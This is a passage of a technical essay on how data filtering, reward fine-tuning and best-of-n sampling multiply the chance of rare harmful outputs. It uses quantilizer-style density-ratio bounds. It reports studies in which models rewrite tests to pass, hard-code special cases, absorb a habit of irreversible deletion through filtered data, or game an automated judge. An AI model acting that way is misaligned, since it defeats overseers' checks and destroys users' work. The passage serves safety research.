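If half the data comes from the top 10% and the other half is unfiltered, the formula gives 5 + 0.5 = 5.5. Adding a constant to every reward has the same effect. If the top 10% get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, adding 0.1 to each gives a maximum weight of 1.1 and a mean of 0.2, so the ratio is again 5.5. The formula assumes that the unfiltered data covers the same prompts as the filtered data. Adding ordinary conversations to a set of filtered coding answers doesn't dilute the selection among coding answers.

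### One threshold for many prompts

A keep rate for a whole dataset can greatly understate how strongly a filter selects among answers to a particular prompt, which is what matters once people use the model. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of answers to an easy prompt and a hard one, and a filter with a single score threshold keeps 19% of the easy prompt's answers and 1% of the hard prompt's. It keeps 10% overall, which suggests a ratio of 10, but the ratio for the hard prompt is 100.

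For the dataset, that is correct, since no pair of prompt and answer becomes more than ten times as common. But 95% of the remaining examples now answer the easy prompt, and users don't change their questions to match. If they ask both prompts equally often, what matters is how strongly the filter selected among the answers to each. The ratio is 1/0.19, or about 5.3, for the easy prompt and 1/0.01, or 100, for the hard one. If the base's expected cost is the same for both, the average bound is

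(5.3 + 100)/2 ≈ 52.6.

The figure of 10 would be right only if users asked the easy prompt 95% of the time, as in the filtered data. If one in 10,000 base answers to each prompt is harmful, using the overall keep rate would limit the harmful share after filtering to 0.1%. The correct limit is about 0.53% on average and 1% for the hard prompt. If a further step selects one answer in 16 for each prompt, the average bound on the increase in cost is a factor of about 842, not 160.

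When base costs are equal, the bound calculated from the overall keep rate is never higher than the average bound, because the average of 1/k across prompts is at least 1 divided by the average k. If the costs differ, the developer should weight each prompt's 1/k by its share of the base's total cost. For example, if an agent rewrites tests mainly when it can't fix the bug, most of the base cost comes from hard prompts, and the average bound is close to 100. If the filter keeps no answers to some prompt, that prompt has no bound, because the model has to work out its answer from other examples.

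Published filters select more strongly on harder tasks. In *Terminal-Universe* (2026), a pass/fail check kept 72% of attempts at tasks within one workspace but 49% of attempts at harder tasks that span several, for ratios of about 1.4 and 2. Filtering raised test scores from 53.2 to 55.4 when the training tasks were harder, but only from 56.0 to 56.4 when they were easier. So developers have the most reason to filter the tasks where the filter selects most strongly. The two ratios differ only slightly, but each rate is an average over many tasks, and the rates for individual tasks could vary far more.

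### Setting a threshold for each prompt

A developer can fix this by keeping the same fraction of answers to every prompt. If the developer draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the k best, no answer becomes more than n/k times as probable as before. In the example, keeping the top tenth for each prompt brings the average bound down to 10.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares keeping the best answer to each prompt with keeping the five best answers overall, using five prompts with four scored answers each. Both rules keep a quarter of the data. The overall rule keeps two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth. The per-prompt rule keeps an answer to the fifth prompt that scores 0.6 and drops an answer to the third that scores 0.7.

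Keeping a fixed fraction of answers for each prompt therefore lowers the standard where the model is weakest. If only 1% of the answers to the hard prompt are correct, nine-tenths of its top 10% are wrong. On the easy prompt, the same rule discards almost half of the correct answers. *Terminal-Universe* suggests that training on failures is most damaging on hard tasks, where this rule would restore most of them. Mixing in unfiltered answers has the same drawback, because lowering the hard prompt's ratio from 100 to 10 would require ten of every eleven training examples for that prompt to be unfiltered.

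Several common adjustments don't change how strongly the filter selects within each prompt. *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025) describes keeping one randomly chosen correct answer per question, so that easy questions don't fill the dataset. This evens out the mix of questions, but correct answers to the hard prompt are still 100 times as common among that prompt's answers as they were before filtering. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes giving unsolved mathematics problems more attempts, for example two at first, then ten, then 100. The extra attempts produce more correct answers to train on, but they don't change the share of attempts that pass, so the ratio stays the same.

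Standardizing the scores works in some cases. One of the filters in *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) measures how many standard deviations each attempt's score is above its task's average, and drops attempts below a threshold. If scores on every task follow a bell curve, a threshold of one standard deviation keeps about 16% of attempts at easy and hard tasks alike. But if the score is pass or fail, a pass is about 2 standard deviations above the average for the easy prompt and about 10 above it for the hard one. The threshold then keeps exactly the passing attempts, so the keep rates are 19% and 1% again. To cap the ratio for any distribution of scores, the developer has to directly set the fraction of attempts the filter keeps.

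The developer can also drop every prompt whose keep rate falls below a floor, such as 5%. The remaining prompts then have ratios of at most 20. But users can still ask questions like the dropped ones, and the calculation gives no limit on harm in those answers.

Low keep rates are also hard to measure. Lambert reports that successful projects have drawn 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt. If one answer in 20 passes, the estimated ratio is 20, but the lower 95% confidence limit on the keep rate is only about 0.26%, so the ratio could be as high as 390. A developer can get a steadier estimate by pooling prompts of similar difficulty. But if keep rates vary within a group, the true average bound is higher than the estimate, for the same reason that a single overall keep rate gives too low a bound.

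### What published figures allow

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives enough detail to measure how strongly most of the web filtering for a large language model selects. After removing near-duplicates, the company applied separate rules to each subject area, then used quality classifiers to remove more text in every area except mathematics. The table below shows the combined effect of the rules and classifiers, in trillions of tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words).

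| Web text | Before filtering | After filtering | Keep rate | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 0.55 | 0.30 | 55% | 1.8 |
| Code | 1.17 | 0.46 | 39% | 2.5 |
| Science and engineering | 3.99 | 2.29 | 57% | 1.7 |
| Other English text | 46.96 | 6.69 | 14% | 7.0 |
| Total | 52.67 | 9.74 | 18% | 5.4 |

The total understates the selection on general English text and overstates it everywhere else. Applying the same rule to all the text would have changed this pattern. Reflection AI found that a widely used set of filters would have removed 80–88% of the technical web text that its own rules had kept in the final dataset, a ratio of between 5 and 8.

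For general English text, the company also repeated the better documents, up to about twice. The final training run used 8.33 trillion tokens of this text, so the average weight of a token in the deduplicated pool was 8.33/46.96, or 0.18. Dividing the maximum weight of 2 by this average gives a ratio of about 11 for the whole process. Relative to the text before near-duplicates were removed, the ratio is about 24, because a page with no copies makes up a larger share of the pool once copies of other pages are removed. Either ratio is valid if the developer measures the base rate of harm on the same pool.

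*Olmo 3* (2025), on an openly documented language model, gives enough information for only a partial conversion. The first filters cut 252.6 billion web documents to 38.8 billion, a ratio of 6.5. After removing duplicates, the developers ranked documents by quality within each of 24 topics and repeated the best ones up to seven times. The web pool held 8.14 trillion tokens and supplied 4.51 trillion to the final mix, so the average weight was 0.55. Dividing the maximum weight of seven by this average gives a ratio of at most about 12.6. But the 6.5 counts documents and the 12.6 counts tokens, so multiplying them doesn't give a reliable overall ratio. A rule against very short pages, for example, can remove many documents but few tokens.

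The developers chose a separate repetition schedule for each topic, so the ratio also varies between topics in ways the figure for the whole pool doesn't show. If a topic's best documents appear seven times, the ratio within that topic is 3.5 when its documents appear twice on average, and 35 when they appear 0.2 times on average.

Repetition can raise the ratio without changing the amount of data. *Olmo 3* compares two ways to draw 250 billion tokens from a pool of a trillion. Taking the top quarter gives a ratio of 4. The developers got better results by repeating the top 5% and filling the rest with single copies of other good documents. With three copies of the top 5%, for instance, the ratio would be 3/0.25, or 12.

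In a later training stage, the Olmo developers added 5.6 billion tokens of mathematical web text that another model had rewritten. A keep rate can't describe this step, so the rewritten text has to count as a new base.

Zhang and colleagues' outcome filter kept only attempts that passed every test. Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 tasks with each of three agent programs, and the filter kept 14,159, 13,583 and 13,078 of these attempts, or between 25% and 27% of each set. The overall ratios of attempts made to attempts kept are therefore between 3.7 and 4.1.

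These ratios can't give the average bound for users, because Zhang and colleagues report passes for each agent program and not for each task or level of difficulty. The tasks ranged from changes of 100 lines of code to changes of more than 1,000. Of these tasks, 3,000 each combined five randomly chosen ones, and an attempt at a combined task passed only if all five parts did. If nearly all the passes came from single tasks, those tasks had a pass rate of about 27%. If the five parts of a combined task each passed independently at that rate, about one combined attempt in 700 would pass. The ratio for combined tasks would then be about 700, compared with about 4 for the filter as a whole.

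## What fine-tuning adds to the risk

A model that copied its filtered training data exactly would write each response as often as it appears in that data. The filter's density ratios would carry over unchanged, so fine-tuning would contribute a factor of 1 to the product. Real models copy imperfectly, and if the fine-tuned model can produce a response that the base never produces, the density ratio for this stage has no upper bound. Carey proves that expected loss is then unbounded if such responses can be arbitrarily harmful.

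### Imitation error and its amplification

A bound is still possible if cost has a ceiling. Let M be the highest cost any response can have. The *imitation error*, e, is the total variation distance between the filtered distribution and the one the model learned, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of responses. At worst, the model has moved a share e of its probability from harmless responses to the most harmful ones, which adds eM to the expected cost. A later selection can multiply the whole amount by 1/q₂. If E[C] is the base's expected cost, the final expected cost is therefore at most

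(E[C]/q₁ + eM)/q₂.

For the probability of harm, M = 1. In the example stack, with b = 0.00001, q₁ = 0.1 and q₂ = 1/16, a perfect copy gives a bound of 0.0016. An imitation error of 0.0001 doubles this to 0.0032, and an error of 0.01 raises it to about 0.16, 99% of which comes from the imitation error.

Only selections made after training amplify the errors it introduces. If the developer ran both selections on the data and trained the model last, the bound for e = 0.01 would be 0.0016 + 0.01, or about 0.012. But the model would then learn from one example in 160 instead of one in ten, and with less data it would probably copy less accurately.

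Nobody can measure e directly for long texts, but Pinsker's inequality limits it to at most √(KL/2), where KL is the KL divergence between the two distributions. To guarantee an error below 0.01 with this bound, a developer would need a divergence below 0.0002 nats for a whole response (a nat is about 1.44 bits), or 0.0000004 nats per token for a 500-token response. Small errors also accumulate with length, so a model that goes wrong on one token in 10,000 goes wrong somewhere in nearly 10% of 1,000-token responses.

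The term eM is pessimistic because it counts every copying mistake as maximally harmful. Most mistakes are probably clumsy phrases or broken formatting, which a later scorer will tend to reject. As with web filters, testers who can recognize the harm can measure how often the trained model produces it, then treat the model as a new base with that rate in place of b/q₁ + e.

### Experiments that filter and then copy

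Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games, each with a flawed score. In Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley as quickly as possible, but the score rewarded it for being far to the right at each moment. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to travel far without falling, but the score rewarded leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the flawed score was the game's ordinary one, which lacked the true measure's penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers.

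For each quantilizer, Carey ranked recordings of human play by the flawed score, kept the top fraction q and trained a neural network to imitate them. In all three games, the quantilizers did better on the true measure than agents trained by reinforcement learning, which earned high scores by exploiting the flaw. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation of all the recordings, and those with larger q did about the same as imitation. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

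In theory, Video Pinball should have been the best case, because it was the only game in which hidden reward could never be positive. Carey names two sources of error that the theorems don't cover. The agent learns from only a sample of human play, and the network only approximates the games it imitates. The small datasets suggest that both mattered. The top 1% comes to about 38 recordings in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball, so a smaller q probably meant a larger e.

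In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar pipeline with language models and added a stage. The model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. It writes its answer in one program file, and a second file tests that answer. Since the model can edit both files, it can pass by rewriting the test. The researchers can check the arithmetic separately, so they know which answers are cheats.

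OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and a filter kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of those kept were cheats. The filter selected very weakly, with a ratio of about 1.03, and it kept every successful cheat. Other models trained to imitate this data almost never cheated. Khalifa and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning with the test result as the main reward, after which two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, cheated more than 96% of the time.

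The fine-tuned models cheated less often than the 1.2% rate in their data, so reinforcement learning made cheating at least 80 times as common. The equivalent quantile of that stage was therefore at most 1/80. Neither model learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. When the researchers used the exact check to remove the cheats before imitation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost never cheated during the same reinforcement learning.

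A few bad examples don't always have this effect. Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever cheated even after the full pipeline, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. In a separate test with 2,000 examples, raising the share of cheats from 5% to 10% or 20% made three small models start cheating sooner and raised the final cheating rate in two of them.

### Harms that depend on the whole training set

The bound for a filter limits the harm contained in a single example. But a model learns from all its examples together, and some harms depend on the combination. If a developer draws N examples independently from the filtered data, the density ratio of the whole set is the product of the individual ratios, which can be as high as (1/q₁)ᴺ. With q₁ = 0.1 and 100 examples, that is 10¹⁰⁰. Even the mild filter in *Countdown-Code* could make a particular set of 15,599 solutions about 10¹⁷⁰ times as probable, and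 a bound with a factor that large rules out nothing. The same problem arises with Taylor's imagined computer, which runs a million harmless trades as a program.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a case where selection alone gave models a trait. It starts with 740,000 ordinary preference pairs, each with a better and a worse answer to a prompt. A small model scored each pair by how much an instruction to have a certain trait, such as sycophancy, increased its preference for the better answer. Training on 25,000 pairs selected by this score made several other models more sycophantic than training on a random subset did. Selection made no pair more than about 30 times as common as it was in the original data, and a pair did not have to be sycophantic to be selected.

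A fine-tuned model can also pick up traits from the model that wrote its training data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment on *subliminal learning*. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers, then train a student model on the rest. The student sometimes starts naming cats as its favourite animal. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports similar results for faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. A preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to it, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it.

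Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested a more dangerous trait. They trained a teacher to delete things, using 150 tasks in which deletion was correct, and then had it write 400 plans for safe tasks such as producing reports. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns for words such as "delete" and "wipe", leaving 64, 245 and 127 plans in three runs.

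Students trained on the remaining plans chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the original model. In a second test, where agents could investigate before acting and their actions took effect, the students irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the original model. A control student, whose teacher had learned reversible actions on the same 150 tasks, scored 6.9% on the first test and 11.2% on the second, so most of the effect came from the trait. The results varied widely between the three students, who scored 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% on the first test.

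A filter that removes every destructive plan has a survival rate of zero, so the survival-rate formula predicts no destructive actions. But the formula counts harmful examples, and here the trait passed without any. The filter itself may have carried the signal. It left plans for only 22, 52 and 38 of the 60 prompts, and the pattern of missing prompts may have reflected the teacher's habit. However, the trait also passed between larger models whose filters kept most of the data, so it can pass without heavy filtering. Dang and colleagues could not find what carried it. They also had a second model check the plans for destructive intent, but it removed only one of 1,200, and the students became no safer.

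These results don't contradict the product bound. The teacher chose deletion in more than 80% of the tasks where it was relevant, so a bound relative to the teacher wouldn't guarantee a low rate. But the results cast doubt on how well filtering removes a trait. If the teacher has a dangerous habit, the developer should count it at its full base rate, even when no example shows it.

Without further selection, such a trait seems to fade. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to prefer owls and passed the preference through ten generations, training each only on filtered numbers from the one before. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer about animals. The first students did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth generation in 21.1%, while the original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. These rates may not be typical, because Vo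 and colleagues chose two of their three teachers for having unusually many outputs that passed the filter. In *Countdown-Code*, by contrast, the next stage rewarded the trait, and its rate rose from near zero to more than 96%.

A test can also miss a trait that a model still has. When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but measurements showed that the models' internal activity had still shifted towards the teachers.

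Nief and colleagues doubt that subliminal learning is a robust effect. In their experiments, it depended on the settings of LoRA, a method that saves compute by training small matrices added to a model and leaving its original weights unchanged. A preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at one setting but was much weaker at others, and the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also nearly vanished when they changed the system prompt between training and testing. The owl and deletion experiments both used LoRA, so they may overstate the risk for developers who train whole models.

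Filtering by final answers can miss a trait in the reasoning that leads to them. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. When told to pass the tests even by writing special cases for them, the model wrote special cases 28% of the time. The researchers kept 146 solutions without special cases, checked many of them by hand, and trained the model on them with the instruction removed. On new problems of the same kind, the model then wrote special cases more often than before training. When the researchers left the instruction in place during training, the rate fell.

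About a third of the kept solutions included reasoning that stated an intention to pass the tests, so the model probably learned to think about the tests. Removing the instruction changed the base distribution in the product bound. Reasoning that was common with the instruction may be very rare without it, and a filter on answers doesn't limit the ratio between those two probabilities. The effect is not universal, since the same data reduced special cases in GPT-4.1, which already wrote many of them. Nobody has tested whether the answers alone would have had any effect.

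Accurate filtering can still work when the harm is visible in the examples, as it did with the exact check in *Countdown-Code*. *Steering RL Training* reports a similar result for reinforcement learning, where interventions that used an exact monitor, such as ignoring samples flagged as cheating, reduced cheating. The resulting models performed at least as well as one trained where cheating was impossible.

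### Rewards with a KL penalty

Fine-tuning on a reward selects more directly, and in the ideal case its equivalent quantile is easy to calculate. Training maximizes the expected reward r minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. As described for training in stages, the optimal distribution multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. If rewards lie between 0 and R, every multiplier is between 1 and exp(R/β). Rescaling divides by the average multiplier, which is at least 1, so no density ratio can exceed exp(R/β) and the equivalent quantile is at least exp(−R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.2, the ratio is at most about 148.

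The exact ratio is often smaller. As with reward-weighted data, it is the maximum weight divided by the mean weight, where the weight is exp(r/β). If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and a quarter of the reference model's answers pass, then β = 0.2 gives a ratio of 3.9. If only 1% pass, the ratio is 60. A filter that kept only passing answers would have ratios of 4 and 100, so the penalty lowers the ratio most on hard prompts.

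With the same cap on the largest ratio, a quantilizer gets a higher expected score than the ideal fine-tuned distribution. In the earlier coding example, where scores run from 1 to 10, the ideal distribution for β = 2 rewrites the test 17% of the time. Its largest ratio is 8.6, and its expected score is 7.5. A quantilizer with the same largest ratio has an expected score of 8.5, which is the highest possible under that cap by Taylor's optimality theorem. But the quantilizer's KL divergence from the base is about 1.7 nats, compared with 0.9 for the ideal distribution, which has the highest expected score possible at that divergence.

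When a second stage uses the same reward and takes the first stage's result as its reference, the exponents add. Penalties of β₁ and β₂ have the same effect as a single penalty β with

1/β = 1/β₁ + 1/β₂.

Two stages with β = 0.2 are therefore equivalent to one with β = 0.1, and the limit on the ratio rises from 148 to about 22,000. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* that the reference for the first reward stage is typically the model after supervised fine-tuning. The penalty then keeps the new model close to one that imitates the filtered data, so the filter's ratio must still be included in the product. A filter with q₁ = 0.1, a reward stage with R = 1 and β = 0.2, and a sampling stage with q₂ = 1/16 have a combined factor of about 23,700. At b = 0.00001, the bound on harm is 0.24, even without imitation error.

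Actual training does not reach the ideal distribution. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) calculated the highest possible reward at each KL divergence for a safety task and a summarization task. Two common training algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well short of that maximum, while best-of-n sampling came close. A model that earns less reward than its KL divergence allows has changed in ways the formula doesn't describe, so the limit of exp(R/β) doesn't apply to it.

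Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove a result that can predict harm before training. They express the change in any second measure of quality as a covariance under the base distribution. If the second measure is cost, then

change in expected cost = Cov(C, density ratio),

where both the cost and the ratio refer to responses drawn from the base. Harm rises only if harmful responses tend to receive above-average weights. In the coding example with β = 2, the covariance is 7.6, which matches the rise in expected cost from 1 to 8.6. A developer could estimate it by scoring base responses, without training anything. But the estimate will miss any harm too rare to appear in the sample.

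### Why a KL limit is weak against rare harm

A moderate KL divergence from the reference model may seem reassuring, but because it is an average, a few responses can become enormously more common as long as the rest change little. Suppose training raises the total probability of harmful responses from b to x and otherwise preserves relative probabilities. The KL divergence is then

x ln(x/b) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − b)).

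The formula gives the lowest KL divergence needed to reach a harmful rate of x, so setting it equal to a KL limit and solving for x gives the highest harmful rate the limit allows. The table compares a KL limit of 4.08 nats with a cap of 160 on the density ratio, which are the KL divergence and largest density ratio of best-of-160 sampling.

| Harmful rate under the base | Highest rate with a KL divergence of 4.08 nats | Highest rate with a ratio cap of 160 |
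| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| 0.00001 | 0.41 | 0.0016 |
| 0.0000001 | 0.29 | 0.000016 |

If harm is 100 times rarer in the base, the ratio cap's guarantee becomes 100 times stronger, but the KL guarantee barely improves because it depends only on the logarithm of the base rate b. To guarantee a harmful rate of at most 0.0016 when b = 0.00001, the KL limit would have to be about 0.0065 nats, which would leave almost no room for training.

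A model would reach these worst cases only if training pushed it towards the harmful responses, which a flawed reward can do. Suppose an exploit has a base probability of 0.00001 and earns a reward of 1, while every other response earns 0. Under the ideal distribution, the exploit's probability is about 0.0015 when the penalty β is 0.2, 0.18 when β is 0.1 and more than 0.999 when β is 0.05.

### Bounded-ratio reinforcement learning

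Some newer methods limit the ratio itself. In *Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), each update is meant to keep every action's probability between 1 − ε and 1 + ε times its previous value. The ideal update usually raises the probability of actions with above-median value as far as the limit allows and lowers the others as far as it allows. The method also allows other limits. If the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is c, the ideal update keeps the top 1/c of actions and makes each c times as probable, so it is a quantilizer with q = 1/c.

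But the cap applies only to a single update. The algorithm takes the current model as its new reference each time, so after k updates an action can be up to (1 + ε)ᵏ times as probable as at the start. With ε = 0.2, that ratio can reach about 165 after 28 updates. In a language model each token counts as an action, so a 28-token response could also become about 165 times as probable in one update while every token stayed within its limit.

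Training may exceed even the limit for one update, because the neural network may be unable to represent the ideal update and the algorithm penalizes deviations from it without forbidding them. Ao and colleagues prove that the ideal update never lowers expected reward, and bound how far the trained model can fall short of it. Those guarantees concern reward, so they don't limit hidden cost relative to the original base. In experiments on simulated robots and video games, the method kept ratios steadier than PPO did and generally matched or exceeded its performance. The language-model tests covered only one small model on competition mathematics.

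## Measuring selection at sampling time

Selection can continue each time someone uses a trained model. The program that runs the model may draw several answers and return the best one, retry until a test passes, or add an instruction to write like an expert. Each of these methods changes the model's usual answer probabilities, and the largest density ratio between the new and usual probabilities multiplies the ratios from filtering and fine-tuning.

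### Best-of-n compared with an exact quantilizer

Give every response a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's ordinary responses that score lower, and assume for now that no two responses tie. One draw ranks below u with probability u, so n independent draws all rank below u with probability uⁿ. This is also the probability that the best of them ranks below u. Ordinary ranks are uniform, so differentiating uⁿ gives the density ratio of a response at rank u:

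p′(a)/p(a) = n·uⁿ⁻¹.

The ratio reaches its maximum, n, at the top rank, so the equivalent quantile of best-of-n is 1/n. The ratio stays at or below n even with ties, because best-of-n can return a response only if it appears among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its probability in a single draw. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) derives an exact formula that allows for repeated responses, and its ratio never exceeds n either.

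A 1/16-quantilizer makes every answer in the top sixteenth 16 times as probable and discards the rest. Best-of-16 makes only the very best answers nearly 16 times as probable. Answers at the quantilizer's cut-off become about 6 times as probable under best-of-16, and 36% of the answers it returns fall below that cut-off. The table compares the two methods when their largest increase in probability is the same.

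| Largest ratio | Mean rank, best-of-n | Mean rank, quantilizer | KL divergence, best-of-n | KL divergence, quantilizer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.875 | 0.64 nats | 1.39 nats |
| 16 | 0.941 | 0.969 | 1.84 nats | 2.77 nats |
| 160 | 0.994 | 0.997 | 4.08 nats | 5.08 nats |

A quantilizer could reach best-of-16's mean rank of 0.941 with a largest ratio of only 8.5. To match the mean rank of best-of-n, a quantilizer needs a largest ratio of (n + 1)/2, so for large n, best-of-n has nearly twice the worst-case risk needed to reach its mean rank. In the earlier coding example, best-of-16 rewrites the test 28% of the time, for an expected score of 8.7 and an expected cost of 13.8. The 0.1-quantilizer scored slightly higher, at 8.8, with a cost of only 10.

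The two methods also differ in which harmful responses they let through. If harmful responses score at the 90th percentile, a 1/16-quantilizer removes all of them, while best-of-16 makes them 3.3 times as common.

Developers can use best-of-n without knowing the cut-off score. It also reaches a higher mean rank than a quantilizer with the same KL divergence, which would reach only 0.920 at 1.84 nats. A developer who cares more about the largest ratio can draw 160 answers and pick at random from the best ten. This keeps the cap at 16 and raises the mean rank to 0.966, but needs ten times as many draws.

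### Retries and prompts

Suppose a program reruns a coding agent until its answer passes a test. With no limit on attempts, every passing answer becomes 1/k times as probable, where k is the share of attempts that pass. A pass/fail filter on training data gives the same ratio.

If the program gives up after n attempts, the ratio for a passing answer is

(1 − (1 − k)ⁿ)/k,

which never exceeds n or 1/k. With k = 0.01 and a limit of ten attempts, it is about 9.6. However, this figure counts the requests on which the program gives up as harmless. Among the answers it does return, the ratio is still 1/k, or 100.

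Suppose that 1% of attempts at a hard task pass, and that a tenth of those passes come from rewriting the test. With unlimited retries, 10% of users receive a rewritten test. With a limit of ten, only about 1% of users do, but most get no answer, and rewritten tests still make up 10% of the answers given.

Retrying more times gets more requests answered but doesn't make the returned answers more reliable. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of robot control, cites work by Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan on choosing code with unit tests. In that work, wrong programs that passed the tests limited the benefit of more samples. People who regenerate an answer until it looks right are also selecting, with their own impression as the score. A developer who counts only the program's retries will miss this selection.

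Prompting can select as well. In a short forum post, *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021), Carey suggests treating a model that generates human-like text as a quantilizer, with q equal to the probability that a person would write the prompt. He concludes that any guarantee is very weak because this q is very low. The reasoning follows from the definition of conditional probability:

P(response | prompt) = P(prompt and response)/P(prompt) ≤ P(response)/P(prompt).

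If a prompt describes a kind of author who wrote one text in 10,000, a type of response can become up to 10,000 times as probable as it was across all the text. Adding best-of-16 raises this cap to 160,000. The prompt's exact wording is far less probable than the kind of author it describes, so a bound based on the wording would be useless. Twenty words that each had a one-in-ten chance of coming next have a combined probability of 10⁻²⁰, which would put the cap at 10²⁰.

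The calculation also assumes a model that only continues text. Once developers have trained a model to follow instructions, a prompt's frequency in human writing and its length are both poor guides to its effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes that a one-line instruction can change behaviour substantially, while a long addition may do little. It is more practical to fix the prompt, measure how often the model's responses to it are harmful, and treat those responses as the base for best-of-n.

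Developers often try several prompts and keep the one that scores best. If they try K prompts, no response is more than K times as probable under the chosen prompt as under an equal mixture of all K. This cap helps only if the developer has measured harm across the whole mixture. The search can also exploit the scorer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a revised prompt that raised the pass rate on one of an automated judge's criteria from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system was no more precise at identifying defects, which was its task.

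### Sampling from a copy of best-of-n

Suppose a developer draws ten answers to each prompt, keeps the best, and trains a model that copies the results perfectly. The developer then runs best-of-16 on the new model with the same score. An answer from the new model falls below the original model's u-quantile of score with probability u¹⁰. The best of 16 falls below it with probability u¹⁶⁰, the same as the best of 160 answers from the original model. In general, best-of-m on a perfect copy of best-of-n is best-of-nm, so the density caps multiply exactly and the equivalent quantile of the pair is 1/(nm).

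Sessa and colleagues use this fact to build up strong selection from small steps. Their method trains a model to imitate best-of-n sampling from a recent version of itself, then updates that version and repeats. With n = 2, ten rounds of perfect imitation would amount to best-of-1,024, although no single round more than doubles any output's probability.

*Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) describes a pipeline in which the multiplication is much faster. A best-of-100 search chooses actions on 1,000 new problems, a control model trains on the results, and the next search uses the improved model. If the model copied the results perfectly and the score stayed fixed, the second search would match best-of-10,000 on the original model, and the third would match best-of-1,000,000. The real pipeline selects less strongly because it mixes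 in data from earlier rounds. It also retrains the network that helps score the candidates.

Unlike the caps, KL divergences don't combine simply. For best-of-n, averaging the log of n·uⁿ⁻¹ over the selected answers gives a KL divergence of

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This is 1.40 nats for best-of-10 and 1.84 for best-of-16, a sum of 3.24. But the combined selection is best-of-160, whose divergence is 4.08. For any n and m, the total exceeds the sum by

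(1 − 1/n)(1 − 1/m),

which here is 0.84 nats. The first stage's 1.40 nats is an average over that stage's own output. The second stage then favours the answers that the first stage had already boosted most. Averaged over the final answers, the first stage's log ratio is 2.25, and adding the second stage's 1.84 gives the correct total, allowing for rounding. A developer who adds up the KL figures for each stage will therefore underestimate the total change whenever both stages use the same score in this way. To get it right, the developer has to compare the final answers directly with the original base.

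The formula for one stage can also overstate the divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely answers, such as yes and no, best-of-n can at most make it always give the better one, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate when the draws rarely repeat. For instance, if no response has a probability above one in 10,000, the paper's result puts the error for best-of-16 below 0.05 nats.

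### How harder selection can lower quality

The same density ratio shows why a larger n can make answers worse. Suppose that a response's true quality equals its rank, except that the score is wrong about the top 5%, which are worthless. A single draw then has an expected quality of 0.45. For best-of-n, the expected quality is

(n/(n + 1))·0.95ⁿ⁺¹,

which peaks at 0.62 when n = 4 and falls to 0.39 when n = 16. A developer could find by testing that best-of-4 works best and train a model to copy its output. If whoever runs the new model also uses best-of-4, with the same score, the result is best-of-16 on the original. Each stage uses a sensible setting, and together they do worse than no selection at all.

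Huang and colleagues derive a more general limit on the damage from scoring errors. Let ε² be the scorer's mean squared error on ordinary responses. With squared error as the cost, best-of-n can raise the average cost to at most nε², so the root-mean-square error on the chosen answer is at most ε√n. They also prove that in some cases the loss of true quality grows at about this rate. By the product bound, the limit for a whole stack is ε/√Q. If ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit is 0.2 for best-of-16 alone and 0.63 for a stack with Q = 1/160.

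One test of best-of-n generated about 20,000 responses per prompt and repeatedly drew smaller samples from them. With the model Phi-3-Mini and n = 8,192, the smallest of four scorers lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 5.6% compared with a single draw, while the other three raised it by between 4% and 13%. The smallest scorer also lowered accuracy by 5.6% on a set of mathematics and chemistry questions, barely more than the 5.5% margin of error. A larger scorer wasn't always better. On harder mathematics problems, a scorer with 3 billion parameters raised accuracy by 42%, and one with 7 billion raised it by 22%.

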